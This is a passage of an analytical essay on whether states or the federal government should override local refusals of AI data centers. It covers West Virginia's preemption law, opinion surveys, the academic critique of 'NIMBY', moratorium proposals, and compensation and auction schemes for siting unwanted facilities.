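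A host can therefore come out ahead only through taxes, jobs or payments. Supporters reply that taxes alone can be enough. CSIS estimates that a mature $1 billion data center typically pays $8 million to $26 million a year in state and local taxes, even after common incentives, though some of that goes to the state.

If this reply is right, it weakens the case for overriding towns. A town that would come out ahead has good reason to accept, so an override matters only for towns that would lose and for towns that turn down a gain. A town might turn down a gain because residents have been misled about water, or because the people who would hear the noise would see little of the tax money. These explanations are plausible, but supporters of an override have to show that one of them is true of the town in question.

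The larger electorate is also friendlier to housing. In the ITIF poll, 58% of respondents supported new housing in their own community and 15% opposed it. For a data center, 26% were in favor and 46% opposed, the worst result among ten kinds of development. Even if nearby land had no other viable use, 49% would rather leave it empty than put a data center there. Moving the decision to the state government doesn't help builders much if voters across the state agree with the neighbors.

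Britschgi accepts this in Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), writing that state preemption is unlikely to rescue data centers because governors and towns are restricting them together. Cities are also removing by-right approval. Britschgi reported that Kansas City ended it for larger data centers in January.

Seb Wride of Public First thinks the opposition reflects worry about AI in general as well as about water and energy. A supporter of preemption could argue that if residents are objecting to AI itself, a zoning board is the wrong place to settle the matter. The decision would then belong with Congress and the states, where builders might not win. Americans in the poll were almost evenly split on building more data centers to train AI.

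### States that override towns

A 2025 West Virginia law, HB 2014, strongly overrides local control of data centers that the state's commerce secretary has certified. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §5B-2-21b* (2025), counties and cities may not enforce rules that limit such a project "in any way". They can't apply local rules on zoning, noise, lighting or views, or require local building permits or inspections. The owner must still follow the state building code and pay local service fees. Lawmakers' reasons included competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026).

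The same law redirects most of the property tax. Only 30% of the new revenue from a certified data center returns to the host county, while half goes to a fund for cutting the state income tax and the rest to other counties and state funds. Allen, Bastress and O’Leary (2025), in *Five Ways HB 2014 Harms Communities, Local Governments, and Schools*, worked out what this would mean for a hypothetical $2 billion data center in Tucker County:

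| Annual property tax from the project | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| County commission | $6.2 million | $4.65 million |
| County schools | $9.3 million | $0 |
| Total kept locally | $15.5 million | $4.65 million |

State school aid would replace much of the schools' loss, but they would still get about $1.9 million a year less than under the old rules. Allen and O'Leary work for a state policy center that is critical of the law, and their table depends on how they read an unclear passage about who receives the county's share, though the 30% figure comes from the law itself. Supporters elsewhere say a host should accept a data center for the tax revenue, but West Virginia took away most of that revenue along with the local veto.

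Some objections came from people who wanted the projects. One critic complained to WV MetroNews (2025) that counties had been courting data centers for months or years before the state changed the terms. A local official quoted by Allen and colleagues feared that counties would now "shy away" from data centers. Julie Bolthouse, who directs land use work at a Virginia conservation group, predicted that the law would attract the developers least willing to protect their neighbors.

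The legislature may yet restore local control. The Senate president has said that some members want to do so, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. A bill to restore it went to committee in January 2026, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists no later step. Arkansas exempted data centers from local zoning and removed the exemption the following year, according to *Data centers in Jefferson County* (2025), an opinion column in the Shepherdstown Chronicle.

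Other states have considered narrower measures. The Pennsylvania Municipal League's *Uniformity vs. Authority* describes two proposals in that state. One would let the state environmental agency select sites and take over approval of construction on them, and the other would give a state-appointed board some local powers over large energy projects. South Dakota, by contrast, passed a law that lets local governments block large data centers and makes the centers cover their own costs. It also rejected a moratorium. The Washington Examiner's columnist, who opposes moratoria, calls this "the right model", so a person can favor building and still want towns to keep their veto.

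Supporters of data centers who want states to be able to overrule a town's refusal have to accept that some states will also overrule towns that want to build. Umatilla, a small Oregon city with more than 20 data centers operating or under development, declared a state of emergency in October 2026 because the governor's pause on permits threatened millions of dollars in tax revenue. Five of six council members voted for the resolution, which authorized legal action, according to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026).

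### The hazardous waste precedent

States tried to overcome local refusals of hazardous waste plants in the 1980s, with poor results. After Massachusetts towns had blocked one plant after another, the state passed a siting law in 1980 that took away a town's power to refuse a plant outright. A developer with the necessary permits could build on industrial land once it had an agreement with the host town, and if the two sides couldn't agree, an arbitrator could set the terms. Michael Wheeler's *Negotiating NIMBYs* (1994) found that the law had not produced a single new plant.

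Massachusetts combined its override with negotiation and payments, so we can't infer from its failure how an override alone would have worked. People also tend to fear toxic waste more than servers. Still, a town without a veto can sue and delay a project, and its residents can vote in the next state election. A developer with other options may therefore go elsewhere, and a governor may choose not to use the override.

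### What the federal government can do

The federal government has done more to speed up its own decisions than to override state or local ones. Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers AI data centers needing more than 100 megawatts. It directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews, arrange loans, grants or tax incentives, and offer federal land, including land on military bases. It does not override local zoning, and MultiState concluded in April 2026 that the administration's orders leave state authority over land use and utilities intact. When Trump demanded in July 2026 that New York reverse its data center freeze, Governor Hochul refused within hours, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*.

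Building on federal land is the main way around a local veto, because local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own property. The Department of Energy has identified four sites for data centers, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. Some of these places may welcome the projects. But residents near Boulder City, Nevada, oppose a data center on federal land. Aaron Ford, then a candidate for governor, told Heatmap News that the government should not be able to do "an end run around zoning".

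A second executive order, from December 2025, called for a federal law to preempt state AI laws. That proposal exempts state laws on data centers but still allows "generally applicable permitting reforms", which the AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* treats as a possible route to overriding local permits. The order also directs agencies to look for funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws". According to The Regulatory Review, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, noted that this part has no exemption for data center laws.

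Some supporters want Trump to go further without waiting for Congress. Overcash (2026), in *How Trump can fight data center bans*, argues that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoria. In April Trump used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry toward national defense, to make two findings on the electric grid and large energy projects, as Sofi (2026) describes in *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout*. Those findings concern power supply, and overruling a county's zoning would go much further. Analysts cited by Davidson (2026) in *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It’s not that simple* say the extent of federal authority over data centers is untested.

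Congress would have a stronger legal basis for acting, and it has precedents. Bracewell (2026), a law firm that represents energy companies, cites as models long-distance power lines and interstate gas pipelines, which a federal agency approves. Britschgi points to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which leaves towns some choice over where a cell tower goes. But they can't effectively prohibit wireless service or reject a tower over radio emissions that meet federal limits. A similar law for data centers could forbid total bans and still let a county choose the site. The comparison is imperfect because a cell tower has to be near its users and a data center often doesn't.

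Congress has so far shown little interest in overriding local control of data centers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking local laws on AI and related infrastructure, and a later attempt to add similar language to a defense bill also failed, according to *Trump's Latest Attack on Communities Facing Data Centers* by Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against the projects. In August 2026 Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, drafted the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026), which would forbid federal agencies from overriding local siting decisions or making federal funds for data centers conditional on a town giving up its powers. The draft covers only non-federal land, so it would not help Boulder City.

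### When an override would be justified

Overriding a town's objections makes sense only if the project produces large net benefits, and the size of the investment is a poor measure of those. The Regulatory Review cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion of data center development in 2025. That figure is planned spending, some of which developers may have moved elsewhere, and it doesn't subtract what the neighbors would have lost.

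There must also be few other sites that are nearly as good. The facility in the earlier example is worth $100 million and costs its neighbors $30 million, for a net benefit of $70 million. If a second site needed $5 million more in power lines but had so few neighbors that local costs were only $1 million, building there would yield a net benefit of $94 million. Forcing the first town to accept the facility would then save the developer $5 million but leave the country $24 million worse off than building at the second site, even though the project at the first site passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. If every other site is closed, the first town's refusal costs the country the full $70 million, plus whatever is lost while the developer searches.

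Finally, local costs have to be small, or somebody has to repay them. A state could replace the veto with a right to damages for neighbors, much as governments pay for land they take for a road. West Virginia's law creates no such right. Having to pay damages would also give a developer a reason to look for the second site in the example, where it would owe $1 million instead of $30 million. All of this makes an override easier to defend at a closed power plant with an unused grid connection than on farmland that a developer chose because it was cheap.

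## The case for local refusal

Many people who want towns to keep the power to refuse data centers accept that some are worth building. They object to letting a company profit by imposing lasting burdens on residents who never agreed to them, under a deal it negotiated before residents knew about it. When an American government takes a house to build a road, it has to show a public purpose and pay the owner, but a developer that wins a rezoning vote generally owes the family next door nothing, even though they may hear the cooling fans for decades.

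### Why residents want the power to say no

In *No Buildout for Billionaires*, Local Progress, a network of progressive local officials, advises its members on how to stop or restrict data centers. It describes companies that seek permits for several sites at once, knowing some will fail, so that they can move on quickly if one town slows them down. It says these companies rely on speed and secrecy and play towns against each other. A council in that position has less time and information than the company, and its best protection is being able to say no.

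Local Progress adapted its guide from a toolkit by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, so the two don't count as independent support. But Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, describes the same source of power despite thinking the facts mostly favor the industry. Technology companies need land, zoning and permits, and Garimella argues that this gives ordinary people leverage over them for the first time in twenty years.

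Opponents also distrust what companies offer in return. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* contrasts the roughly $2 million that Meta gave to schools in Crook County, Oregon, over a decade with the $29 million in property tax that the county gave up in 2024. The comparison is loose because the $29 million includes exemptions for other companies, but a resident who saw both figures might still reasonably prefer the tax revenue to the donations.

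The institute doubts that the country needs so many data centers. It cites an estimate that AI companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to make the construction profitable. So far, the evidence goes against this argument. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that vacancies are at an all-time low and that Anthropic pays $15 billion a year to use data centers owned by SpaceX. Demand could still fall, and Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) warns that if a data center stops buying power, other customers will be left paying for the transmission lines. But a utility could require the company to cover that cost, so this is a better argument for strict contracts than for refusal.

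Another advantage of refusal is that a council can usually reverse it. A town that rejects a data center can approve one later, when it knows more about noise and electricity bills, but it can't easily remove a campus once it is built. This argument is strongest when the harms are uncertain and the offer is likely to return. It was weaker in Jay, where the mill closed in 2023 and the town had trouble finding another use for it.

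Supporters of building can reply that people who refuse data centers still use them, and so leave the burden to other towns. That complaint applies poorly to Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, because her region holds 13% of the world's data center capacity, according to *The Fight Over Data Centers* (Nazaryan, 2025). Customers also pay for the services they use. If the price doesn't cover the harm to neighbors, the company could charge more and compensate those neighbors.

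### Four demands behind one label

A senior Trump administration official told Nazaryan that the country can't let "NIMBYism" undermine its ability to compete. Schlossberg calls herself a NOTE instead, short for "Not Over There, Either". The NIMBY label lumps together at least four demands, some much easier for a developer to meet than others.

The NIMBY label describes someone who thinks the facility should exist but objects to the site. That person may be selfish, or may be right that a better site exists, such as one with fewer neighbors. A developer can respond by moving the buildings, leaving more space around them or paying the people who live nearby.

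People who say "not on these terms" would accept a data center under a better deal. They might want quieter fans, full property taxes or a guarantee about their electricity bills. They are asking for payment or redesign, so they should be the easiest opponents to satisfy, provided they trust the developer to keep its promises.

"Not yet" is a request for time to study the effects or write rules. A company can't meet that request directly with money, although it could pay for the study or agree in advance to follow whatever rules result. But it is hard to know when the wait would end. Food & Water Watch wants an immediate halt until regulators have fully dealt with a list of harms that includes climate change, job losses and deepfake videos. No government is likely to manage that soon, so such a halt could last indefinitely.

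Someone who says "not anywhere" thinks companies shouldn't build AI data centers at all. Moving the project to the next county or offering a payment doesn't answer that objection. Redesign can help only if the person objects to something engineers can change, such as pollution.

Developers and critics disagree about how much redesign can achieve. Many developers offer to bring their own power to avoid straining the grid, which Food & Water Watch calls a "delusion". The group cites an estimate by the utility company Exelon that exempting one 480-megawatt customer from grid charges would cost residential customers $121 million a year, or about $26 per household. Regulators could answer that objection by making the customer pay the charges. The group also argues that new solar or wind power built for a data center could have replaced a fossil fuel plant, and this objection is harder to answer.

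One person can make several of these demands, and the demands are hard to tell apart at public hearings. A zoning board rules on land use, so a resident who thinks AI is bad for society has good reason to talk about water instead. Another may say "never" while hoping for a better offer.

Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026) reported a survey in which nearly half of respondents supported a temporary construction ban, but only 34% would oppose a data center near their home. At least a tenth of respondents must therefore have supported a pause without opposing a data center nearby, which fits "not yet" better than "not here". The firm behind the survey, Milltown Partners, advises AI companies and found less than half as much local opposition as Gallup did, so the overlap between the answers is more informative than the totals.

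Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, studied the arguments opponents make outside of polls. They used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centers, then sorted opponents' arguments by topic. Of these arguments, 42.8% concerned the use of scarce resources, 34.2% concerned disputed or secretive siting processes, and 13% expressed general political opposition to data centers. Reddit users are not typical of the public, and the researchers told the model to count any post that raised concerns about water or electricity as opposed. Even so, the 34.2% share suggests that many people object to how companies and officials make these deals. A developer could partly address that objection by being open earlier.

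### The academic critique of "NIMBY"

Researchers were criticizing the NIMBY label decades before AI data centers existed. In *NIMBYs and LULUs* (1992), William Freudenburg and Susan Pastor described three common explanations of local opposition: residents are ignorant or irrational, they are selfish, or they are prudent. Freudenburg and Pastor thought the third deserved more attention. For example, a resident who can't check a company's noise estimate may be sensible to refuse if the company would lose little by being wrong.

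The geographer Robert Lake went further in *Planners' Alchemy Transforming NIMBY to YIMBY* (1993) and questioned whether society needs the facilities at all. A hazardous waste plant is one response to hazardous waste, and it suits the companies that produce the waste. Another response is to make those companies produce less. A town that blocks the plant may therefore be blocking industry's preferred solution rather than the public interest.

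These arguments are mostly about how to interpret opposition, and they don't establish how many opponents are selfish. Maarten Wolsink, a Dutch researcher, tried to find out through surveys on wind power. In *Wind Power and the NIMBY-Myth* (2000), he reserved the term "NIMBY" for people who want wind turbines built but hope others will bear the burden, as in the prisoner's dilemma among towns. He distinguished them from those who reject wind power everywhere, those who turn against it during planning, and those who object to a badly designed project. Few opponents fit the strict definition. Views about the landscape mattered more, and Wolsink blamed many failed projects on planning systems that gave residents little say. In *Invalid Theory Impedes Our Understanding* (2006), he urged other researchers to stop using the language of NIMBY.

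In *Rethinking NIMBYism* (2009), Patrick Devine-Wright proposed instead that people resist a project when it threatens a place they are attached to and that forms part of their identity. His article is mainly theoretical, but it fits some data center disputes. Schlossberg's group fought the Digital Gateway, a plan for 37 data centers beside the Manassas National Battlefield Park, where thousands of soldiers were killed or wounded in the Civil War. People who want to protect a battlefield may gain very little personally from doing so. In August 2025 a judge ruled that the county had approved the rezoning for the project improperly.

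Some opponents, however, do want the facility built elsewhere, as did the Massachusetts towns that kept out hazardous waste plants. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that fewer than four in ten voters supported building data centers nationally, and even fewer supported building them near their own homes.

The ITIF poll gives a rough minimum for the share of people who want data centers but not nearby. Support for building more data centers in America for everyday uses was 16 points higher than support for building one in the respondent's own community. If respondents had the same sort of building in mind for both questions, at least 16% held this view. For data centers that train AI, the gap was only 5 points. Surveys may also undercount selfish motives, because people don't like to admit to them.

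### Data centers compared with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran an experiment in 2026 to test whether opposition to data centers is ordinary NIMBYism. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports that the researchers recruited a politically representative sample of 809 American adults and randomly assigned each person to evaluate a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. That would put about 200 people in each group.

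Respondents said how they would feel about having their facility within 10 miles of home. They also rated how much it would benefit themselves, their neighborhood, their town, their state and the country, and wrote down their thoughts. The researchers chose the other facilities for what they share with data centers. People associate warehouses with a big technology company, Amazon, but expect them to bring more jobs. Nuclear plants raise environmental fears but aren't linked to big technology companies. Landfills take up land but are obviously necessary.

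Participants liked warehouses the most and landfills the least, and preferred a nuclear plant to a data center. They expected data centers to help the country almost as much as nuclear plants, but to help their own towns less than any of the other facilities would. Data centers were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. A third of the people who evaluated a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Of those who evaluated a data center, 15% mentioned jobs, and a fifth of that group were skeptical. Participants thought data center developers were the most likely of the four types of developer to break promises or hurt a community to get ahead.

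The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of a warehouse, landfill or nuclear plant, but that when they evaluate a data center they are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large." Kutner's *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (2026) reports a similar point from Maura Austin, one of the researchers.

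The results don't fully support that conclusion. Random assignment shows that people react differently to the four facilities, but not why, because data centers differ from warehouses in power use and jobs as well as in their connection to AI. The finding about local benefits also looks like an ordinary weighing of pros and cons. Only about six people made the skeptical comments about jobs. A better test would describe the same building to everyone, but tell half that it will run AI models and half that it will store medical records.

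Other surveys suggest that local effects help explain the opposition. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), opposition to data centers in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. Meanwhile, the share of people who expected AI to harm the country showed no statistically significant change (42% to 39%). Heavy AI users were much less likely to be negative about AI than people who never used it (29% against 54%), but almost as likely to oppose local data centers (60% against 64%). If people opposed data centers mainly because of their views on AI, heavy users should have been noticeably more willing to live near one.

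Only 14% of opponents in Gallup's follow-up survey cited negative views of AI as a reason, while half cited resources, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a November 2025 survey that measured support on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, compared with 0.37 for petrochemical plants, 0.57 for car factories and 0.61 for warehouses. People seemed to view data centers much like ordinary industrial projects, although the survey preceded most of the rise in opposition.

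Dislike of AI probably explains some of the opposition to data centers. In the ITIF poll, support for more data centers was 11 points lower when the purpose was training AI than when it was everyday computing. But dislike of AI doesn't explain why opposition rose so quickly in 2026, when views of AI barely changed.

### When opponents want nothing built

Even a minority who oppose AI on principle would be a problem for the usual approach to siting, which assumes that most people want the facility somewhere. O'Hare and colleagues state this assumption openly, starting from a project with a technically acceptable site and "at least a prima facie case" for building it somewhere. They also suggest that the two sides in a siting dispute probably agree more on overall goals than the two sides in a fight over social welfare laws.

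On those assumptions, negotiated payment is a sensible remedy, because everyone wants the facility built somewhere and the payment makes hosting it worthwhile. Payment does little for people who want nothing built anywhere, like the opponents of nuclear power whom O'Hare and colleagues treat as an exception. Someone who thinks AI will do great harm may see a check for living near the servers as a bribe, since it doesn't reduce that harm. In the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), 22% of people who didn't support a local data center would accept only a payment above $1 million.

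Some conservatives make the same point about economic benefits. A writer in The Federalist describes how data centers in Quincy, Washington, helped pay for a new high school, hospital and library over 20 years, but argues that talking about such benefits won't persuade skeptics because it doesn't address their fears.

A local veto is a poor tool for these opponents too. If the developer builds in the next county instead, the town avoids the noise but has done nothing about AI. People understandably use the veto anyway. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and a council meeting is one of the few places where an ordinary person can directly affect the industry.

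### Proposals for a national moratorium

A national moratorium would fit the demand for "not anywhere" better, because a developer couldn't avoid it by moving to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025, and Food & Water Watch made its case for one in March 2026. *What's in It for Me?*, a memo by Sagatelova and Becker (2026) for the center-left think tank Third Way, reports that a handful of lawmakers had floated the idea by July. The memo calls residents' concerns legitimate but sets them against what it describes as a compelling national interest.

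Clark and colleagues asked 2,187 Americans about a national ban in March 2026. Thirty-five percent supported it, 20% opposed it and 45% weren't sure. They then asked everyone who hadn't supported a national ban about a state ban, and those who hadn't supported that either about a county ban. In total, 52% supported a ban at some level.

About 10% of the sample supported both some kind of ban and a data center in their own county. Clark and colleagues think these people were confused, and some probably were, but the two answers can be consistent. A person might want nobody to build, and still want the tax revenue for their own county if somebody is going to build anyway. Towns that bid against each other with tax breaks are in much the same position.

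The main objection to a blanket ban is that it applies to good and bad sites alike. Companies are converting the former Sears headquarters in Illinois and idled aluminum smelters in Kentucky and Maryland into data centers. A national ban on new data centers could stop projects like these as well as those on farmland beside people's homes.

In the worked example, every proposed project either brings a net benefit of $70 million or does net harm of $20 million. A permanent ban would beat approving everything only if more than 78% of the projects were harmful. Now suppose that a one-year pause costs each good project $7 million, and that regulators use the year to learn how to reject all the harmful ones. The pause would beat approving everything if more than 26% were harmful. A pause is therefore much easier to defend than a permanent ban, as long as the government uses the time to sort the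 projects. If it doesn't, the pause only delays the good and harmful projects by a year.

A national ban is also hard to reconcile with the case for local refusal. If residents should decide because they will live with the consequences, Jay's residents had as much right to accept a data center as other towns have to refuse one. Supporters of a national ban need a different argument, based on harm that crosses town lines, such as carbon emissions or the effects of AI. They would then be overriding willing towns for the good of people elsewhere, which is the same reason supporters of building give for overriding unwilling towns.

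## The case for paying host communities that remain free to refuse

Forcing a data center on an unwilling town and banning one from a willing town both take the decision away from the people who would live beside it. The alternative is to let the town decide, so that the developer has to offer terms the town will accept. O'Hare and colleagues built their 1983 book around this idea. They used "compensation" to mean anything that reduces the loss a neighbor expects, including quieter fans as well as money.

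They defended payment mainly because it leads to better decisions about what to build. They thought fairness was a weaker argument, since poor electricity customers could end up compensating a rich landowner.

### How payment separates good projects from bad ones

In the earlier worked example, a developer that had to satisfy the neighbors could afford the $30 million this would take for the good version of the facility, but not the $120 million for the harmful one. Payment therefore gives neighbors less reason to fight a good project, and a harmful project fails because its developer can't afford to compensate them.

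Having to pay also changes what developers propose, because a company that will owe neighbors money has a reason to buy quieter equipment or look for a site with fewer neighbors. O'Hare and colleagues cite evidence from 1979 that government agencies made more efficient decisions when they had to compensate people.

This test can reject good projects if the developer collects only a small part of the benefits. A developer that could charge customers only $25 million couldn't afford the $30 million, so a project worth $70 million more than it costs would fail. If data center developers don't capture all the benefits, as CSIS argues, the government would have a reason to contribute to the payment.

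Officials could do without payments if they knew every cost and benefit and could overrule any opponent. O'Hare and colleagues call that impossible and describe compensation as "merely difficult".

### What a neighbor expects to lose

O'Hare and colleagues write a neighbor's expected net cost (ENC) as a formula:

ENC = Σ PᵢCᵢ − Σ PⱼBⱼ − M

Cᵢ is the cost of one possible harm, such as noise, and Pᵢ is the neighbor's estimate of the chance that it will happen. Bⱼ is the value of a possible benefit, and Pⱼ is the chance of receiving it. M is any money the neighbor is certain to receive. Σ means adding up all the harms or all the benefits. A developer wants to reduce the total to zero or below, and each of the five kinds of compensation changes a different part of the formula.

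| Kind of compensation | Data center example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Money | An annual check to nearby households | Raises M |
| Conditional compensation | A guarantee of house values | Raises Pⱼ, the chance of a benefit |
| In-kind compensation | A new park to replace lost open land | Raises Bⱼ, the value of a benefit |
| Protection | Independent monitoring, or a fire engine | Lowers Pᵢ, the chance of a harm |
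| Impact mitigation | Quieter fans | Lowers Cᵢ, the cost of a harm, or sometimes Pᵢ |

A homeowner might see a 40% chance that her house will lose $50,000 in value and a 90% chance of noise as bad for her as losing $10,000. She might also see a 50% chance of tax cuts worth $8,000 to her. Her expected net cost would be $20,000 plus $9,000 minus $4,000, or $25,000.

Quieter fans that cut the cost of the noise to $2,000 would lower her total to $17,800. If the developer also promises to cover any fall in her house's value, and she fully trusts the promise, it is worth another $20,000 to her, so she expects to come out $2,200 ahead.

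If the developer thinks there is only a 5% chance that the house will lose value, it expects to pay $2,500 for a guarantee she values at $20,000. O'Hare and colleagues describe a similar deal for a hazardous waste plant, whose neighbors worry less about an explosion than about future buyers who might fear one. A siting board might order an expensive fire control system, which would do little to reassure those buyers. A guarantee addresses the neighbors' main worry and costs a safe operator almost nothing, but the two sides will probably find this deal only if they talk directly.

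The guarantee's value also depends on how likely the homeowner thinks the company is to pay. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it will refuse or go out of business, the guarantee is worth only $10,000 to her and she still expects to lose $7,800. The formula probably understates her reluctance, because it ignores people's dislike of large risks.

Cash can be the wrong kind of payment even when the amount is generous. In *The Role of Compensation for Siting Noxious Facilities*, Kunreuther, Kleindorfer and Yaksick (1985) describe a $1.6 billion coal plant in Wyoming that was halted by a lawsuit over possible environmental damage. Environmentalists turned down $15 million because it looked like a bribe. They later accepted half as much, $7.5 million, in a trust fund that addressed their concern by preserving 60 miles of the Platte River, where whooping cranes and other migratory birds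 live.

### Why a neighbor would negotiate

O'Hare and colleagues draw the neighbor's choice as a decision tree. The neighbor loses 10 units if the project goes ahead without compensation and nothing if it fails. They leave the probabilities as symbols, but if, for example, fighting from the start has a 40% chance of stopping the project, a neighbor who fights loses 6 units on average (60% of 10).

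If the neighbor has no prospect of payment, negotiating gains them nothing and may make them look weak. If looking weak cut the chance of stopping the project to 30%, negotiating would be worth −7, so the neighbor should fight.

Now add the possibility of a payment of 13, which would leave the neighbor 3 units ahead. Suppose negotiating has a 50% chance of producing that deal, a 20% chance of ending with no project and a 30% chance of ending with an uncompensated project. Its value is:

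(0.5 × 3) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.3 × −10) = −1.5

That is much better than −6. O'Hare and colleagues add that a neighbor who negotiates can't end up worse off than one who fights. That is true of the worst result, which is −10 either way, but negotiating can make that result more likely. With a 10% chance of a deal, a 10% chance of no project and an 80% chance of an uncompensated one, negotiating would be worth −7.7, which is worse than −6, so the neighbor should fight.

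A right of refusal removes that danger. If nobody can build without consent, the neighbor can always secure a payoff of zero by refusing, and even a 10% chance of the deal gives talking an expected payoff of 0.3. Payment and a veto therefore work better together than either does alone, because payment gives people a reason to talk and the veto protects them from a loss if they do. In practice the council usually holds the veto, so it protects a neighbor only if the council would use it on her behalf.

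### Auctions for a facility nobody wants

Somebody still has to set the price. A legislature can set a single rate, as when Massachusetts gave towns $1 per ton of waste processed at certain plants, but one rate can't suit every town. A state agency could decide case by case, if both sides trusted it. In *Not On My Block You Don't*, O'Hare proposed that towns compete by naming the payment they would need.

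*A Market Approach to Siting Transmission Facilities in Minnesota and North Dakota* (Lu, 1977), a thesis that O'Hare supervised, explains how this would work. Each town bids the compensation it would require. The developer adds each bid to the cost of building in that town and chooses the lowest total. A town that asks for $20 million would lose to one that asks for $28 million if building in the first town cost $15 million more.

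Towns may ask for more than hosting would cost them, though. Suppose a data center would cost town A $20 million, B $28 million, C $40 million and D $52 million. Building costs are the same everywhere, and no town gains anything if the center goes elsewhere. If the lowest bidder hosts the center and receives its own bid, A has a reason to ask for $27 million. If A overestimates B's bid and asks for $30 million, the center goes to B and does $8 million more local damage than it would have done in A.

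According to Kunreuther and colleagues, O'Hare suggested solving this with a second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder hosts the facility but receives the second-lowest bid. A would bid $20 million and receive B's bid of $28 million. A's bid now affects whether it hosts but not how much it receives, so it has no reason to exaggerate. B has no reason to bid too low either, because if it won with a bid of $19 million, it would receive only $20 million to cover a loss of $28 million.

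In 1986 Kunreuther and Kleindorfer published a sealed-bid scheme for facilities that a whole region needs, such as a waste plant. The towns that avoid the plant pay the one that takes it. The 1985 paper gives these rules for it:

1. Each town secretly bids the compensation it would need.
2. The lowest bidder hosts the plant and receives its own bid.
3. Every other town pays its own bid divided by the number of other towns.

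If four towns bid, each losing town pays a third of its bid, so a town that exaggerates its bid by $3 million pays an extra $1 million if the plant goes elsewhere.

A cautious town that knows nothing about the others will choose the bid that leaves it equally well off whether or not it hosts. With n towns, that bid is (n − 1)/n times the sum of its loss as host and its gain if the plant goes elsewhere. If the four towns have the same losses as before and each would gain $20 million from having the plant elsewhere, A's loss and gain add up to $40 million, and it bids three-quarters of that, or $30 million.

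| Town | Loss as host | Bid | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (host) | $20 million | $30 million | Receives $30 million | $10 million |
| B | $28 million | $36 million | Pays $12 million | $8 million |
| C | $40 million | $45 million | Pays $15 million | $5 million |
| D | $52 million | $54 million | Pays $18 million | $2 million |

The plant goes where it does the least harm, and every town is better off. But the losing bidders pay $45 million and the host receives only $30 million. Nobody can simply return the other $15 million to the towns, because they would bid differently if they expected a refund.

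If the towns knew each other's figures, A would raise its bid to just under $36 million. C and D would cut theirs to $36 million and pay $12 million each. A would still host, and the surplus would almost disappear. A town that changed its bid based on a wrong guess about the others' figures could end up hosting the plant for less than its loss.

Minehart and Neeman designed an auction with no surplus in *Effective Siting of Waste Treatment Facilities* (2002). The lowest bidder still hosts, but the second-lowest bid sets the compensation, and the towns share that cost in proportion to the waste they produce. In this example, each town bids the full difference between hosting the plant and having it elsewhere, so A bids $40 million and B bids $48 million. If all four towns produce equal amounts of waste, each one's share is $12 million. A receives the other three towns' shares, a total of $36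 million, for a net gain of $16 million, and the other towns gain $8 million each.

A losing town could reduce its payment by bidding a little less, but it might then have to host the plant for too little money. Minehart and Neeman show that when there are many towns, none can gain much by bidding dishonestly. *Hazardous Facility Siting When Cost Information is Private* finds that when harm crosses town lines, getting honest answers often requires payments that conflict with common views about who deserves compensation.

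Schemes in which the other towns pay suit data centers poorly, because a town gains almost nothing when the servers go elsewhere. If that gain were zero in the four-town example, a cautious town A would bid only $15 million to accept a $20 million loss, and the other three towns would pay and get nothing in return. O'Hare's version, in which the developer pays, makes more sense. But by 1983 O'Hare and colleagues thought the legal arrangements for an auction were too daunting, and they recommended direct negotiation instead.

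### Holdouts and extortion

Lu adapted the auction to the problem of getting a power line across many people's land, which also affects data centers. Two utilities wanted to build a 427-mile line from North Dakota to Duluth, Minnesota, and offered landowners record fees of $5,000 to $15,000 a mile. By December 1976 they had obtained only 23% of the easements they needed in Minnesota. The damage varied greatly from farm to farm, since a tower could prevent the use of a rotating irrigation system on a field but would hardly affect a pasture.

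If a developer commits to a route before it starts buying land, owners along that route can hold out for a high price. Lu proposed first asking every landowner in a wide corridor for a binding price. The utility would then compare the total cost of many possible routes and buy only along the cheapest. If one owner asked for too much, the line would go through other land.

This fails if the corridor is narrow or the neighbors agree to bid high together. Lu's answer was to widen the corridor wherever bids looked suspicious. If that was impossible, the state could take the land for a fixed price several times the usual fee, although those owners would lose the freedom to refuse.

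A data center campus needs only one site, which makes it easier for the developer to go elsewhere and limits how much a town can demand. A town facing $30 million in costs might demand $90 million from a project worth $100 million. If the developer agrees, the project does just as much good overall, but the developer or its customers keep less of the gain. The public loses if the two sides bluff for too long and a good project falls through. But if another suitable town would accept $35 million, the first can't hold out for much more than that.

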